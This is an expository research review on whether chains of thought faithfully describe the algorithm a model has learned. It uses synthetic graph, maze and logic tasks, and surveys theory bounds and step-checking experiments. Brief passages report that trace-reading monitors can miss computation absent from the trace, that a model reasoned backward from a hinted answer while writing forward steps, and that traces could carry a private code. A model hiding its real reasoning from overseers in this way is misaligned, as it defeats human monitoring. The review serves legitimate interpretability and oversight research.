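# Does a Chain of Thought Show the Algorithm a Model Has Learned? Evidence from Synthetic Graph Tasks

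## What it means for a written trace to be faithful, and why graphs are used to test it

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. It usually looks like working: a sum done in parts, or a search that tries one route and then another. A trace is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Readers often assume that it does, and so do many researchers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 papers on chains of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and estimated that 21.7% of them rest a central claim on the trace being an account of what went on inside the model. (GPT-4o, itself a language model, did the sorting from excerpts, so the figure is rough.)

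The assumption matters to people who oversee AI systems because many of them do so by reading traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes automated monitors that scan a model's trace and flag signs of misbehaviour. Such a monitor can miss anything that drives the model's behaviour but doesn't appear in the trace.

For most questions, it is hard to test whether a written trace is faithful, because nobody can write down in advance what an accurate account would look like. Synthetic graph tasks, such as finding a path through a computer-generated maze, remove part of this difficulty. They can be solved with textbook procedures, and a program can check each written step against the procedure.

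### How a written step can affect the answer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols) through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the results of the previous one. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. The network's intermediate results do not appear in the output.

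The new token then goes back in as input. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the loop in one line. If $T_k$ is the text after $k$ rounds and $M$ is the network, then

$$T_{k+1} = T_k \oplus M(T_k),$$

where $\oplus$ means that the new token joins the end of the text. Each round starts from the text and from nothing else. In practice models keep a cache of earlier internal results, but it only saves time: it holds nothing that the network could not work out again from the tokens.

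A trace can matter to a model's computation because the model reads back the tokens it writes. Korbak and colleagues explain that within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and that it can return to the lower layers only by being written as a token and read back in. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore do only so many steps in a row before it has to write something down. A long enough calculation must pass through the trace at some point, though a short one doesn't have to.

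None of this shows what the text means. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word in each interval. That person can solve hard problems, but may do several sums mentally and write only the result, or may use a private shorthand. In their arithmetical example of such a shorthand, a process that computes each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) from the earlier ones could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, as long as it subtracts ten from each number it reads back. The process would need the written numbers to get its result, but a reader who took them at face value would be wrong about every one.

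### Graphs and ways of searching them

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with connections between them, called edges. In a directed graph each edge has a direction, so the edge A→C allows travel from A to C but not back. A path is a sequence of edges in which each edge begins where the previous one ended. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether any path leads from one given node to another, and path-finding is the problem of producing such a path. A maze is a graph whose nodes are the open cells, with an edge between each pair of open cells that touch.

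Breadth-first search visits every node one edge away from the start node, then every node two edges away, and so on, keeping a queue of nodes still to visit. No path to the goal has fewer edges than the first one it finds.

Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it can, then backs up to the most recent node with an untried edge and continues from there. In a finite graph, it will find a path if one exists, though not necessarily the shortest. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses it as a model of multi-step reasoning because it involves branching, remembering visited nodes and backtracking, and because the steps of a search, written in order, already form a trace.

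*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A\* search. A\* gives each node $n$ a score $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$, where $g(n)$ is the length of the path from the start to $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the length remaining, and it expands the open node with the lowest score. In a maze, the usual estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. This estimate never drops by more than the length of the step taken, so A\* returns a shortest path.

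Each of these procedures is a series of small operations, such as visiting a node or adding it to a list. Researchers can write these operations out as text, place the text between the problem and its solution, and train a network on the result.

### Four questions about a trace

Four things about a model's output are easy to run together.

- Answer correctness: does the final answer solve the problem, whatever the trace looks like?
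- Trace validity: is every step of the trace a legal step of the stated procedure on the given problem? A program decides.
- Causal dependence: would the answer change if the trace were different?
- Faithfulness: does the trace describe the computation that produced the answer?

Anyone with the problem and the output can check correctness and validity. Testing causal dependence requires altering the trace and running the model again. Faithfulness is even harder to test because it requires comparing the trace with the learned algorithm, the procedure the trained network actually carries out, which can't be determined from the text alone.

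A correct answer does not imply a valid trace, and a valid trace implies a correct answer only if the checker enforces this. The maze checker in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) rejects any trace whose search leads to a different path from the one the model then gives, so a valid trace there does imply a correct answer. The checker in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which uses synthetic school arithmetic, looks at which quantities a step uses but not at how the step combines them, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

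Validity and causal dependence are independent. A flawless trace may have no effect on the answer, and a model that does rely on its own text will follow a mistake in it to a wrong answer. A trace can also be faithful without being valid, as when the network runs a faulty search and the trace accurately describes it. Barez and colleagues accept this, though it is hard to reconcile with their list of criteria, which they call jointly necessary and which includes sound reasoning.

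Definitions differ on whether the answer must depend on a trace for the trace to be faithful. A network could in principle finish a small search inside its first forward pass and then write an accurate account of it, which the later passes ignore. That account is faithful by the plain definition but not by that of Barez and colleagues, who require causal dependence among other things. The disagreement is partly about a word, but it affects what an experiment can establish. If changing the trace doesn't change the answer, the trace is unfaithful by their definition, but by the plain definition it may still be faithful, because it could be accurate even though the answer didn't depend on it.

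Faithfulness can concern two links, one from the model's computation to the text and one from the text to the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) explicitly distinguishes them and claims results only for the link from text to answer. Others use the word "faithful" for that link alone. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the trace, and unfaithful when the prompt influences the answer directly, bypassing the trace. This condition is useful, but a model can meet it while choosing its written steps by a method that the trace doesn't show.

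In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) define exactly how an answer can depend on the written reasoning. Their networks do arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 on reaching 97. For the prompt 2 × 9 − 19, the written step might be 18 − 19 and the answer 96, which is −1 after wrapping. If the 18 is replaced with 30, a network that reasons stepwise returns 11 because it computes its answer from the written step alone, while a network that skips the step still returns 96 because it computes from the prompt alone. Without such a change, the two networks produce the same output on every problem. Wang and colleagues point out that they also fit a training set of consistent examples equally well, so flawless training data cannot by itself determine which one a network will learn.

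*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes a weakness of tests that edit the text, which is that deleting a fact from the trace does not delete it from the model, and the model may reconstruct it. The paper says such edits measure contextual faithfulness. To test the link from computation to text, which they call parametric faithfulness, the researchers erase the content of a written step from the network's parameters and then ask for the answer without a trace. If the answer changes, that is evidence that the step described something the network relied on. In a graph task, the facts are mostly in the prompt, which lists every edge, so a network can rebuild a missing step from there.

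### One small graph, four models

Suppose the task is to get from S to G in a graph with the edges S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D and D→G. The only path is S→B→D→G. A depth-first search that tries branches in alphabetical order goes to A and then C, reaches a dead end, returns to S, and then reaches G through B and D.

Suppose four models attempt the task, and suppose for the first two that we have been able to see inside.

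| Model | Inside the network | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward searcher | Works out each step from the graph and the text so far | S→A, A→C, C dead end, S→B, B→D, D→G | S, B, D, G |
| Backward searcher | Goes from G back to D, B and S, then writes a standard forward search | S→A, A→C, C dead end, S→B, B→D, D→G | S, B, D, G |
| Model with an illegal step | Unknown | S→A, A→D, D→G | S, B, D, G |
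| Model with a foreign trace | Unknown | S→C, C→A, A dead end, S→D, D→B, B→G | S, B, D, G |

Every answer is correct. The forward and backward searchers wrote the same text, token for token, so a checker will pass both, and even a careful reader cannot tell them apart from this output. But only the forward searcher's trace is faithful. The backward searcher's trace reports a detour to C that played no part in finding the path, and it leaves out the work that started from G.

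Barez and colleagues describe a case, from work by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a real language model behaved much like the backward searcher. The model received a trigonometry problem along with a hint that the answer was 4. Its trace worked forward to 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had started from the 4 and worked back to an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead there.

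The backward searcher needs no hidden memory either. The prompt stays in the text, so every forward pass can use the same internal results for the prompt, including the outcome of the backward search. The number of layers limits how far back the model can search. Going back three edges takes few layers, but a very long path would need more than the model has.

We can tell the two searchers apart by testing whether their answers depend on the trace. We cut the trace off after B→D, write "D dead end", and let the model continue. The forward searcher takes its next step from the text, so it has no open branches left and outputs that there is no path. The backward searcher gives the same answer as before because S, B, D, G is still available from the prompt.

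Jia and Mu run tests of this form on pretrained models. They make the model continue writing from the altered step. If they instead showed it the whole altered trace and asked for the answer in a new turn, it could solve the original question again from the beginning. They sort the results into silent bypass, where the model gives the old answer without comment; self-correction, where it points out the error and recovers; and error propagation, where it follows the error to a wrong answer.

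However, the edit can mislead in both directions. A forward searcher might look D up in the list of edges before going on, find D→G, continue to G, and give the old answer. That is the same result the backward searcher gives, even though the forward searcher's unedited trace was accurate. A backward searcher might choose its steps from G backwards, then copy its final answer from the text. Marking D as a dead end would then change the answer, showing that the answer causally depends on the trace, but the trace would still be unfaithful. The model would also probably never have written the altered trace itself, so it may not behave as it normally does. Jia and Mu concede that their edits are unnatural, and defend them partly because deployed models increasingly receive wrong steps from elsewhere, such as tools or other models.

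Learning how a network chose its steps requires examining its internal activity. Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from that activity. If a probe could identify B rather than A as the right branch from S before the model had written anything, that would be evidence against a pure forward search, but not decisive evidence, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Researchers therefore also change the activity and see whether the answer changes. A deliberate change to either the activity or the trace is called an intervention.

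The model with the illegal step produced an invalid trace, because the graph has no edge A→D. Read literally, the trace gives the path S, A, D, G, but the model answered S, B, D, G, so it cannot have copied its answer from the trace. The trace may still have helped, because it lists D and G in the right order and a later forward pass could have used that, but testing this would require editing the trace.

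The foreign trace comes from a graph with the edges S→C, S→D, C→A, D→B and B→G, none of which are in the given problem. Read as a search, it cannot describe how the model found its path. The answer may still depend on the trace, because its tokens might give the network extra forward passes to work in, or might carry information in some private code, like the Catalan numbers with ten added. The last two models both have counterparts in practice. Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers that solved mazes after writing traces that the researchers' checker rejected. Some of these transformers were trained on swapped traces, which are taken from other problems.

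Behaviour alone is therefore limited evidence of whether a trace is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) check whether commercial models reason consistently across pairs of opposite questions. They give the same caveat about their own measure, that consistent behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for a trace to be faithful to the internal computation.

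### What graph tasks offer, and what they leave out

The first reason to use graphs is that a program can check the trace. In the mazes used by Valmeekam and colleagues, each line of the trace is a fixed command, such as adding a cell to the list of cells to explore. The checker executes the commands in order and stops at the first illegal one. They contrast these traces with those of DeepSeek's R1, a large reasoning model that can write dozens of pages on a simple query. R1's prose can be read in several ways, and outsiders do not have its training data.

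Researchers can also generate as many synthetic problems as they need. Puduppully and colleagues use a generator called iGSM, whose word problems each have an underlying graph in which the nodes are quantities and an edge means that one quantity is needed to compute another. Its creators estimate that it can produce more than 90 trillion distinct solution templates, before counting changes of names and numbers. Because every test can use new problems, researchers need to worry much less that a model has memorised the answers.

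Experimenters can also adjust the difficulty by training a model on short problems and testing it on longer ones. The longer problems are out of distribution, meaning of a kind or size that did not occur in training. The forward and backward searchers perform equally well on the five-edge graph, but their performance should differ on longer paths. This is because a search inside one forward pass is limited by the network's number of layers, while a written search can continue for as long as there is room to write.

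The models are also small. Those of Wang and colleagues have three layers, and those of Puduppully and colleagues have 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A research group can train a model this small from scratch, inspect every training example, and then train it again with only one thing changed, such as the traces. Nobody outside a large company can do that with a leading commercial model, and even inside one it would be very expensive.

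Using graph tasks narrows the question considerably. A checker compares the text with the textbook procedure, but the model may have learned an entirely different algorithm. Passing the check shows that the trace is valid. The known procedure helps test faithfulness only by giving researchers a definite hypothesis about what to look for inside the network.

Graph tasks also avoid many of the problems that make ordinary traces suspect. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so it doesn't have to rely on half-remembered facts. There are no user's views to agree with, and normally no hint that could influence the answer without appearing in the trace. In most everyday reasoning, by contrast, "valid" has no exact meaning because there is no agreed list of legal steps.

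I think the most serious gap, more serious than size, is the absence of ordinary language. Korbak and colleagues expect large models to use words in their traces roughly as people do, because those models first learned from enormous amounts of human writing. A network trained only on maze traces has not learned how people use words. If it doesn't use "dead end" in the ordinary sense, that is weak evidence about a model trained on thousands of human sentences containing the phrase.

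Puduppully and colleagues agree that one cannot extrapolate directly from small synthetic models to the largest ones. They add that failures in such a simple setting are harder to dismiss, because their main model learned only from valid traces and nothing in its training rewarded concealment. This seems right for the narrow claim that a correct answer does not guarantee a valid trace, since one clear counterexample under good conditions is enough. It does not show how often a large model's trace goes wrong, and it does not address the link from computation to text, as they acknowledge.

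## Theory: when a graph problem cannot be solved without written steps

By working out what a given number of layers can compute, theorists can sometimes determine whether a network could solve a graph problem in its first forward pass, without examining a trained model. If it could, the steps it writes afterwards may play no part in finding the answer. Otherwise, the written steps must contribute to the computation, though not necessarily in the way they describe.

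Each layer can combine information from many positions in the text at once, but the number of layers stays the same however large the graph is. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that a circuit of fixed depth, made of gates that compare a count with a threshold, can therefore imitate any transformer that answers without a trace. If a widely believed but unproven conjecture is true, such circuits cannot decide reachability on graphs of every size.

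*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results on how many written tokens a transformer needs to overcome this limit. With $t$ written tokens, a transformer can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, finishes in $t$ steps. But if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer cannot solve reachability in general, again assuming the usual conjectures.

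### How far one forward pass can reach

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact limit on the size of graph a simplified transformer can handle, which the arguments above do not. The network has to decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes in an undirected graph, where every edge can be travelled both ways. The limit depends on the graph's diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, counted in edges along the shortest path. A network with $L$ layers can get every pair right in every graph of diameter up to $3^L$.

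It does this by multiplying matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ is a table with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues also put 1s along the diagonal. The same entry of $A^k$ then counts the walks of $k$ steps from $i$ to $j$, where a step may stay put, so it is above zero exactly when $j$ is within $k$ edges of $i$. An attention layer multiplies its input by itself to score which positions match, then multiplies by the input again to collect what those positions hold. It can therefore cube a matrix:

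$$A \;\to\; A^3 \;\to\; A^9 \;\to\; A^{27}$$

Two layers reach 9 edges and three layers reach 27. A search that writes one hop at a time needs at least 27 tokens to go as far as three layers can without writing any. But with just one more token, the written search can follow a 28th edge, which the three-layer network cannot reach.

Ye and colleagues also prove that for any $L$-layer network with no negative weights, there is a graph of diameter $3^L + 1$ that it gets wrong. If the network ever links two nodes that have no path between them, such a graph can be built around that error. If it never does, the distance information travels can at most triple with each layer. The networks they trained, whose weights could be negative, had the same limit. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart and unreliable beyond that, while three-layer networks became unreliable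 beyond 27 edges. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

A written trace is least likely to be necessary on small or densely connected graphs, where most nodes are only a few edges apart. On those graphs, even a flawless written search may include steps that the network did not need to write down.

### What a network learns without a trace

A network may not learn a solution even if it can represent it. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. They counted a graph as solved only if the network classified every pair of nodes correctly. The networks solved almost every new graph of the same kind, but almost none made of two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other). Adding layers and searching over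 training settings didn't help.

A lack of layers cannot explain the failure, because two layers can span the 9 edges between the ends of a ten-node chain, and any two nodes in the same clique share an edge. The networks had learned, at least in part, to judge whether two nodes are connected by counting each node's edges. This rule works in random graphs, where two nodes that each have many edges are usually connected. In two separate cliques, every node has many edges, so the networks wrongly predict that nodes in different cliques are connected.

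Ye and colleagues trace this reliance on edge counts to training graphs that were too large for the network. Suppose two nodes are 12 edges apart and the correct label is "connected". Two layers of matrix multiplication can't find the path, so training can reduce the error only by making the network rely more on edge counts. Graphs with separate parts reduce that reliance, because edge counts predict connections between the parts that don't exist. Which effect is stronger depends on the share of connected graphs that are too large for the network. When the researchers removed all graphs of diameter above 9, standard transformers generalised to the chains and did better on the cliques. Making the training graphs too easy also hurt performance. One-layer networks, whose limit is 3, failed on longer chains if they were trained only on diameters up to 2.

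None of this involved a trace, but it affects how we should interpret one. A network that counts edges would pass a test on held-out random graphs. If its training had also taught it to write out a search, its answers would be right and the search might be valid, but neither would reveal the edge counting. Two chains or two cliques would be a better test than another thousand random graphs.

### How long the trace must be

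Amiri and colleagues study how long a trace must be when a graph problem cannot be solved in one pass. They consider transformers with hard attention, a simplification in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. (In ordinary attention, a head takes a weighted average over positions.) They show that if the trace grows more slowly than the input, a small part of the input can be fixed so that the rest no longer affects the answer. A problem therefore requires a long trace if the rest of the input can still affect the answer however a small part is fixed.

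The clearest such problem is parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so it can't be determined without knowing every bit. Amiri and colleagues turn parity into reachability by building a ladder of nodes. Each rung has one node for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A 0 in the string adds edges from each node to the node with the same label on the next rung, and a 1 adds edges to the node with the opposite label. A path leads from the first "even" node to the last "even" node exactly when the number of 1s is even.

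In the worst case, a trace for reachability must grow at least in proportion to $|E| \log |V|$, where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $|V|$ the number of nodes. This is roughly the length of the edge list when nodes are written as binary numbers. Breadth-first search achieves this rate. Many individual graphs have much shorter solutions.

In the accompanying experiment, four-layer transformers had to decide whether one node could be reached from another in random directed acyclic graphs of 5 to 35 nodes. The answer was yes for half of the questions, and for those the researchers sampled short and long distances equally often. Transformers trained to write out a breadth-first search before answering were nearly perfect and those trained to answer immediately were at chance, except on 5-node graphs, where both reached about 90%. Amiri and colleagues suggest that there are too few distinct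 5-node graphs to learn the written procedure from.

The chance-level result suggests that training failed to find a solution without a trace, and it leaves open whether one exists at these sizes. No path in a 35-node graph has more than 34 edges, and four layers of the kind that Ye and colleagues analyse can reach nodes 81 edges away. The comparison is inexact, because the networks of Amiri and colleagues read a list of directed edges from left to right, while those of Ye and colleagues receive the whole matrix at once. Amiri and colleagues also emphasise the difficulty of learning. Transformers have trouble learning functions in which changing any one of many input bits can flip the answer, and a trace breaks such a function into steps that each depend on little of the input.

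Tomlinson and colleagues derive a similar bound in a different way, using a model of a transformer called the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). It limits how much information can move through the text while the network produces one token. At any point in the text, only a summary of a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individually looked-up tokens can pass from the text before that point to the text after it. If the trace is too short, there are always two graphs with different answers that look identical to the network at every step, so it gets one of them wrong. Reachability again needs a trace that grows at least in proportion to the number of edges.

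The two abstractions give different results for parity, which requires a long trace under hard attention but none in the BAPO model, where a single bit can carry the running parity across the cut. Their agreement on reachability makes that bound more credible, because it doesn't depend on one idealisation of attention.

Branching increases the number of tokens the trace needs. If every node has exactly one outgoing edge, the task is only to follow a given number of hops. Tomlinson and colleagues show that one token per hop is then enough, no matter how many other edges the prompt lists.

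The researchers also tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on graphs with up to 101 nodes and at most three edges per node. With hidden reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell towards chance as the graphs grew. With it on, accuracy was almost perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in line with the size of the graph. Gemini also did much better when it had room to reason. These results show that the models use more tokens on larger graphs, but not that they need that many. Better evidence of how many they need comes from a test in which the researchers switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to write a visible trace of a set length. Traces of 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words were enough for near-perfect accuracy even at 101 nodes. The theory predicts that 200 words would also fail on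 large enough graphs.

### Which problems gain from a trace

On this theory, a trace should help most on problems that take many steps. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found the opposite in one large test. Their main data are statements of propositional logic, not graphs, but the proofs are depth-first searches with backtracking. Lean, a program that verifies proofs, can check each step. They fine-tuned pretrained models to label statements true or false, some by writing the proof first and others by answering directly. Training used proofs up to the median length, and the test used longer ones.

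In the title, "boule" refers to a broad, shallow problem set, with many different statements that each need few steps, and "baguette" refers to a narrow, deep one, with less variety and longer proofs. The figures below are percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 7 billion parameters for the pigeonhole problems and 32 billion for the rest.

| Problems | Shape | Correct, answering directly | Correct, with a trace | Trace never reached an answer |
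|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of statement | Broad | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 |
| Implications only | Broad | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 |
| Is an item in a list? | Narrow | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow and deep | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 |

The raw scores can mislead because the proportion of true statements differs between training and test. On the pigeonhole problems, a model that always answered "false" would have scored about 87%. Tong and colleagues therefore also computed scores that weighted true and false statements equally. Direct answers still scored higher on the pigeonhole problems, at 90.5% against at most 59.4% with a trace. On implications, the trace's advantage shrank from about 42 points to between 7 and 11.

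The benefit on the broad problems seems to come from writing the trace at test time. Tong and colleagues took models that had already learned from proofs and trained some further to answer directly and others to keep writing proofs. On implications, median accuracy was 30% for the models that answered directly and 57% for those that wrote proofs. The proofs did not have to be right, however. In a separate check of one 7-billion-parameter model per problem set, only 39% of the correct answers on implications came with a trace that passed Lean's checks throughout, compared with 90.5% on the list problems.

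The trace hurt on deep problems mostly because the model failed to finish long proofs. In about half of the pigeonhole tests it kept writing until it reached the length limit, and only about 14% ended in a wrong label. This doesn't contradict a theorem about what a transformer could do if it carried out every step correctly. The direct models may also have had an easier task than the proof lengths suggest, because the pigeonhole set consists of 36 underlying conditions, each written with every possible arrangement of brackets. A model could learn to recognise a condition instead of working it out, and checking whether an item is in a list doesn't require a chain of steps.

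Tong and colleagues also built a simpler graph task. Symbols form separate chains, and the model has to say whether one symbol leads to another. The trace lists all the symbols in a chain. As the number of chains grew, one-layer transformers that answered directly became much worse at distances beyond those in training, while those with traces stayed accurate. But longer chains favoured direct answers. Doubling the chain length required doubling the direct model's width but quadrupling the width of the model with traces, because the one symbol that mattered was harder to pick out of a longer list. However, the pairs with the answer "no" always came from different chains, never from the same chain in reverse order, so a model could answer by recognising which chain each symbol belongs to, without following any edges.

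The Kempner Institute's web summary, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), gives this dilution of information as the reason long traces hurt. But the full study presents dilution as established only for the chains, and identifies unfinished traces as an important cause in the logic problems.

### Search algorithms as traces, and what the proofs leave open

A lower bound shows that a short trace will fail. To show that a particular kind of trace can work, theorists construct a network by hand and prove that it carries out the algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* does this for depth-first search with a two-layer network. The first layer copies each token into the one after it, so the token for the end of each edge also contains the edge's start. In the second layer, one attention head raises the score of every node that the current node has an edge to, and cancels the increase for nodes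 already in the trace. Another head raises the score of the node the search came from, but by less, so the network backs up only when there is no unvisited node to move to. A single layer could pick the next node only if its size grew with the square of the number of nodes.

In this construction the network needs the trace, because it is the only record of where the search has been. The trace is also close to a faithful account of the search, but it can become less faithful with more layers. For $k \geq 3$, a network of $k$ layers can check before each move whether some branch leads to the goal within $1 + 2^{k-3}$ edges, and take that branch if so. This range is 9 edges with six layers and 129 with ten. In the five-edge graph from S to G, a four-layer network can go straight to B and skip the detour to C.

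Such a trace is a valid depth-first search if the checker allows branches to be explored in any order, and it may also be necessary if the graph is large. But it doesn't show why one branch was chosen over another. The network would work partly like a forward searcher and partly like something close to the backward searcher, and neither checking that the trace is valid nor proving that it is needed would reveal the backward part.

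Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026) count the steps exactly in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*. Their two-layer network searches a tree of $n$ nodes depth-first in $2(n-1)$ steps, going down and up each edge once. Another two-layer network runs Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A\* without the estimate of the remaining distance. It needs only $n-1$ steps because attention finds the nearest unvisited node in one operation, whereas an ordinary program has to search for it.

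But a "step" here is a long vector of numbers that goes back into the network whole. In the case of Dijkstra's algorithm, one vector holds the current best distance to every node and marks which nodes the search has visited. Nobody could read that as a sentence, and a model that writes words would need many of them to record as much. (Networks that reason in vectors are a research subject of their own, usually called continuous thought.)

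The lower bounds also don't require the trace to be readable. Amiri and colleagues prove their bound for traces that can use any symbols, even an unlimited number of different ones, so a private code like the Catalan numbers with ten added would satisfy it as well as plain English. They do show that the content of the tokens matters for parity, where a trace of identical filler dots would have to be longer than any polynomial in the length of the input. So the tokens must carry information, but a reader may not be able to tell what it is.

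These proofs also do not show that training produces the constructed network. Dutta and colleagues do not train a model, and they note that other constructions may do the same job. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the same of its own network, which performs a randomised depth-first search on trees.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that its two-layer network can learn to search, and that the trained network works on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. The conditions are narrow, though. The first layer is fixed in advance, and every training example is the same graph with its nodes renamed. If the starting weights are all exactly equal, the head responsible for backtracking never becomes active under one common convention for the calculation.

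A model that can carry out the right steps may still not do so. Tomlinson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, with its hidden reasoning off, to decide whether a string had more 1s than 0s by counting them one at a time. It often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total. With hidden reasoning on, the same model was almost always right.

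## Checking traces step by step against the algorithm

Step-by-step checks show what a trained network actually writes, unlike proofs, which set limits on what a network could do. Valmeekam and colleagues checked traces for mazes, and Puduppully and colleagues did the same for school arithmetic. Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati worked on both studies, so the two teams were not independent.

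### The maze task and its trace format

Valmeekam and colleagues first posted the maze study in 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Each problem is a 30 by 30 grid of cells, some of them walls, with a start and a goal. The network has to give a path from the start to the goal, and any path through free cells counts as correct, even if it isn't the shortest.

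The mazes come from five generators. Wilson's algorithm, Kruskal's algorithm and a randomised depth-first search all produce mazes without loops, so only one route joins any two cells without backtracking. Kruskal's mazes tend to have short dead ends, while the depth-first ones have long corridors and few junctions. The Drunkard's Walk starts with solid wall and carves out cells by wandering at random, producing caves with open chambers and loops. Searchformer-style generation randomly turns 30% to 50% of the cells into walls and discards grids that are unsolvable or too easy.

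The network is a version of Qwen2.5, a small open language model, with about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary cut down to maze tokens. The researchers trained it from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with an A\* trace and a shortest path. They trained one network only on Wilson mazes and another only on Searchformer-style mazes.

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, introduced the trace format for Searchformer, a transformer that solves mazes and box-pushing puzzles. The format has two operations. "Create" adds a cell to the open list, which holds the cells that the search has found but not yet explored. "Close" moves a cell to the closed list, after which the search looks at its neighbours. Each operation takes five tokens: the command, two coordinates, and the cell's A\* costs $g$ and $h$. Their example is a maze of 3 by 3 cells, with the start at (0, 2) and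 the goal at (1, 0):

```
create 0 2 c0 c3
close  0 2 c0 c3
create 0 1 c1 c2
close  0 1 c1 c2
create 0 0 c2 c1
create 1 1 c2 c1
close  0 0 c2 c1
create 1 0 c3 c0
close  1 0 c3 c0
```

The start has only one free neighbour, (0, 1), because (1, 2) is a wall. From (0, 1) the search finds (0, 0) and (1, 1), both with a total score of 3. It explores (0, 0), finds the goal next to it, and stops once it has closed the goal. Following the search back from the goal gives the path (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), which the network then writes as its answer.

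### What the maze checker rejects

The checker carries out the operations on its own open and closed lists. It reports only the first error because one illegal operation usually makes later ones illegal too. The seven kinds of error would look like this in the small maze.

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | An operation is malformed | A "create" with one cost missing |
| Wall exploration | The trace creates a wall cell | Creating (1, 2) from the start |
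| Invalid neighbour | The new cell does not touch the cell just closed | Creating (1, 0) from (0, 1) |
| Not in open list | The trace closes a cell it never created | Closing (1, 1) straight after the start |
| Already closed | The trace closes a cell twice | Closing (0, 1) again |
| Goal not reached | The trace ends before closing the goal | Stopping after closing (0, 0) |
| Trace–plan mismatch | The search is legal, but the answer is a different path | Answering with the path through (1, 1) |

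In the mismatch example, the path through (1, 1) is legal and just as short, so the answer is correct. The trace still fails, because the search it records reached the goal through (0, 0).

The checker is less strict about the order of the search. In the 2025 version of the study, it also flagged a trace for closing a cell while one with a lower score was still on the open list. The published breakdown of errors doesn't include this category, so a trace can apparently count as a legal search without following A\*'s order.

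### Correct paths after invalid searches

On its own kind of maze, the Wilson-trained network found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those correct answers came with a valid trace. The network trained on Searchformer-style mazes did worse on both measures, with 56.2% correct and valid traces for 81.1% of the correct answers. This is how it did on all five kinds of maze:

| Test mazes | Correct answers (%) | Correct answers with a valid trace (%) | Solved with an invalid trace, per 100 mazes |
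|---|---|---|---|
| Searchformer-style (as in training) | 56.2 | 81.1 | 10.6 |
| Drunkard's Walk | 62.1 | 85.2 | 9.2 |
| Wilson | 40.8 | 89.0 | 4.5 |
| Kruskal | 44.6 | 93.0 | 3.1 |
| Depth-first | 19.9 | 85.4 | 2.9 |

The model's correct answers were least likely to have a valid trace on the mazes it had trained on. One possible reason is that these Searchformer-style mazes have loops, so several routes can lead to the goal, and a model has more ways to end up with a correct path even when its search has gone wrong. The Drunkard's Walk caves also have loops, and they come second in the last column.

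A separate experiment on length used 50,000 training problems. On problems like those in training, the network answered 67.8% correctly, and 87.9% of its correct answers had a valid trace. On the hardest set, it answered 16.2% correctly, and 51.8% of those answers had a valid trace. It therefore solved about 8 in every 100 of the hardest problems with a valid trace and another 8 with an invalid one.

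The same calculation for the familiar problems gives about 60 solved with a valid trace and, again, 8 with an invalid one. Since only the number solved with a valid trace fell, these results don't show that the network had become better at reaching answers without a proper search.

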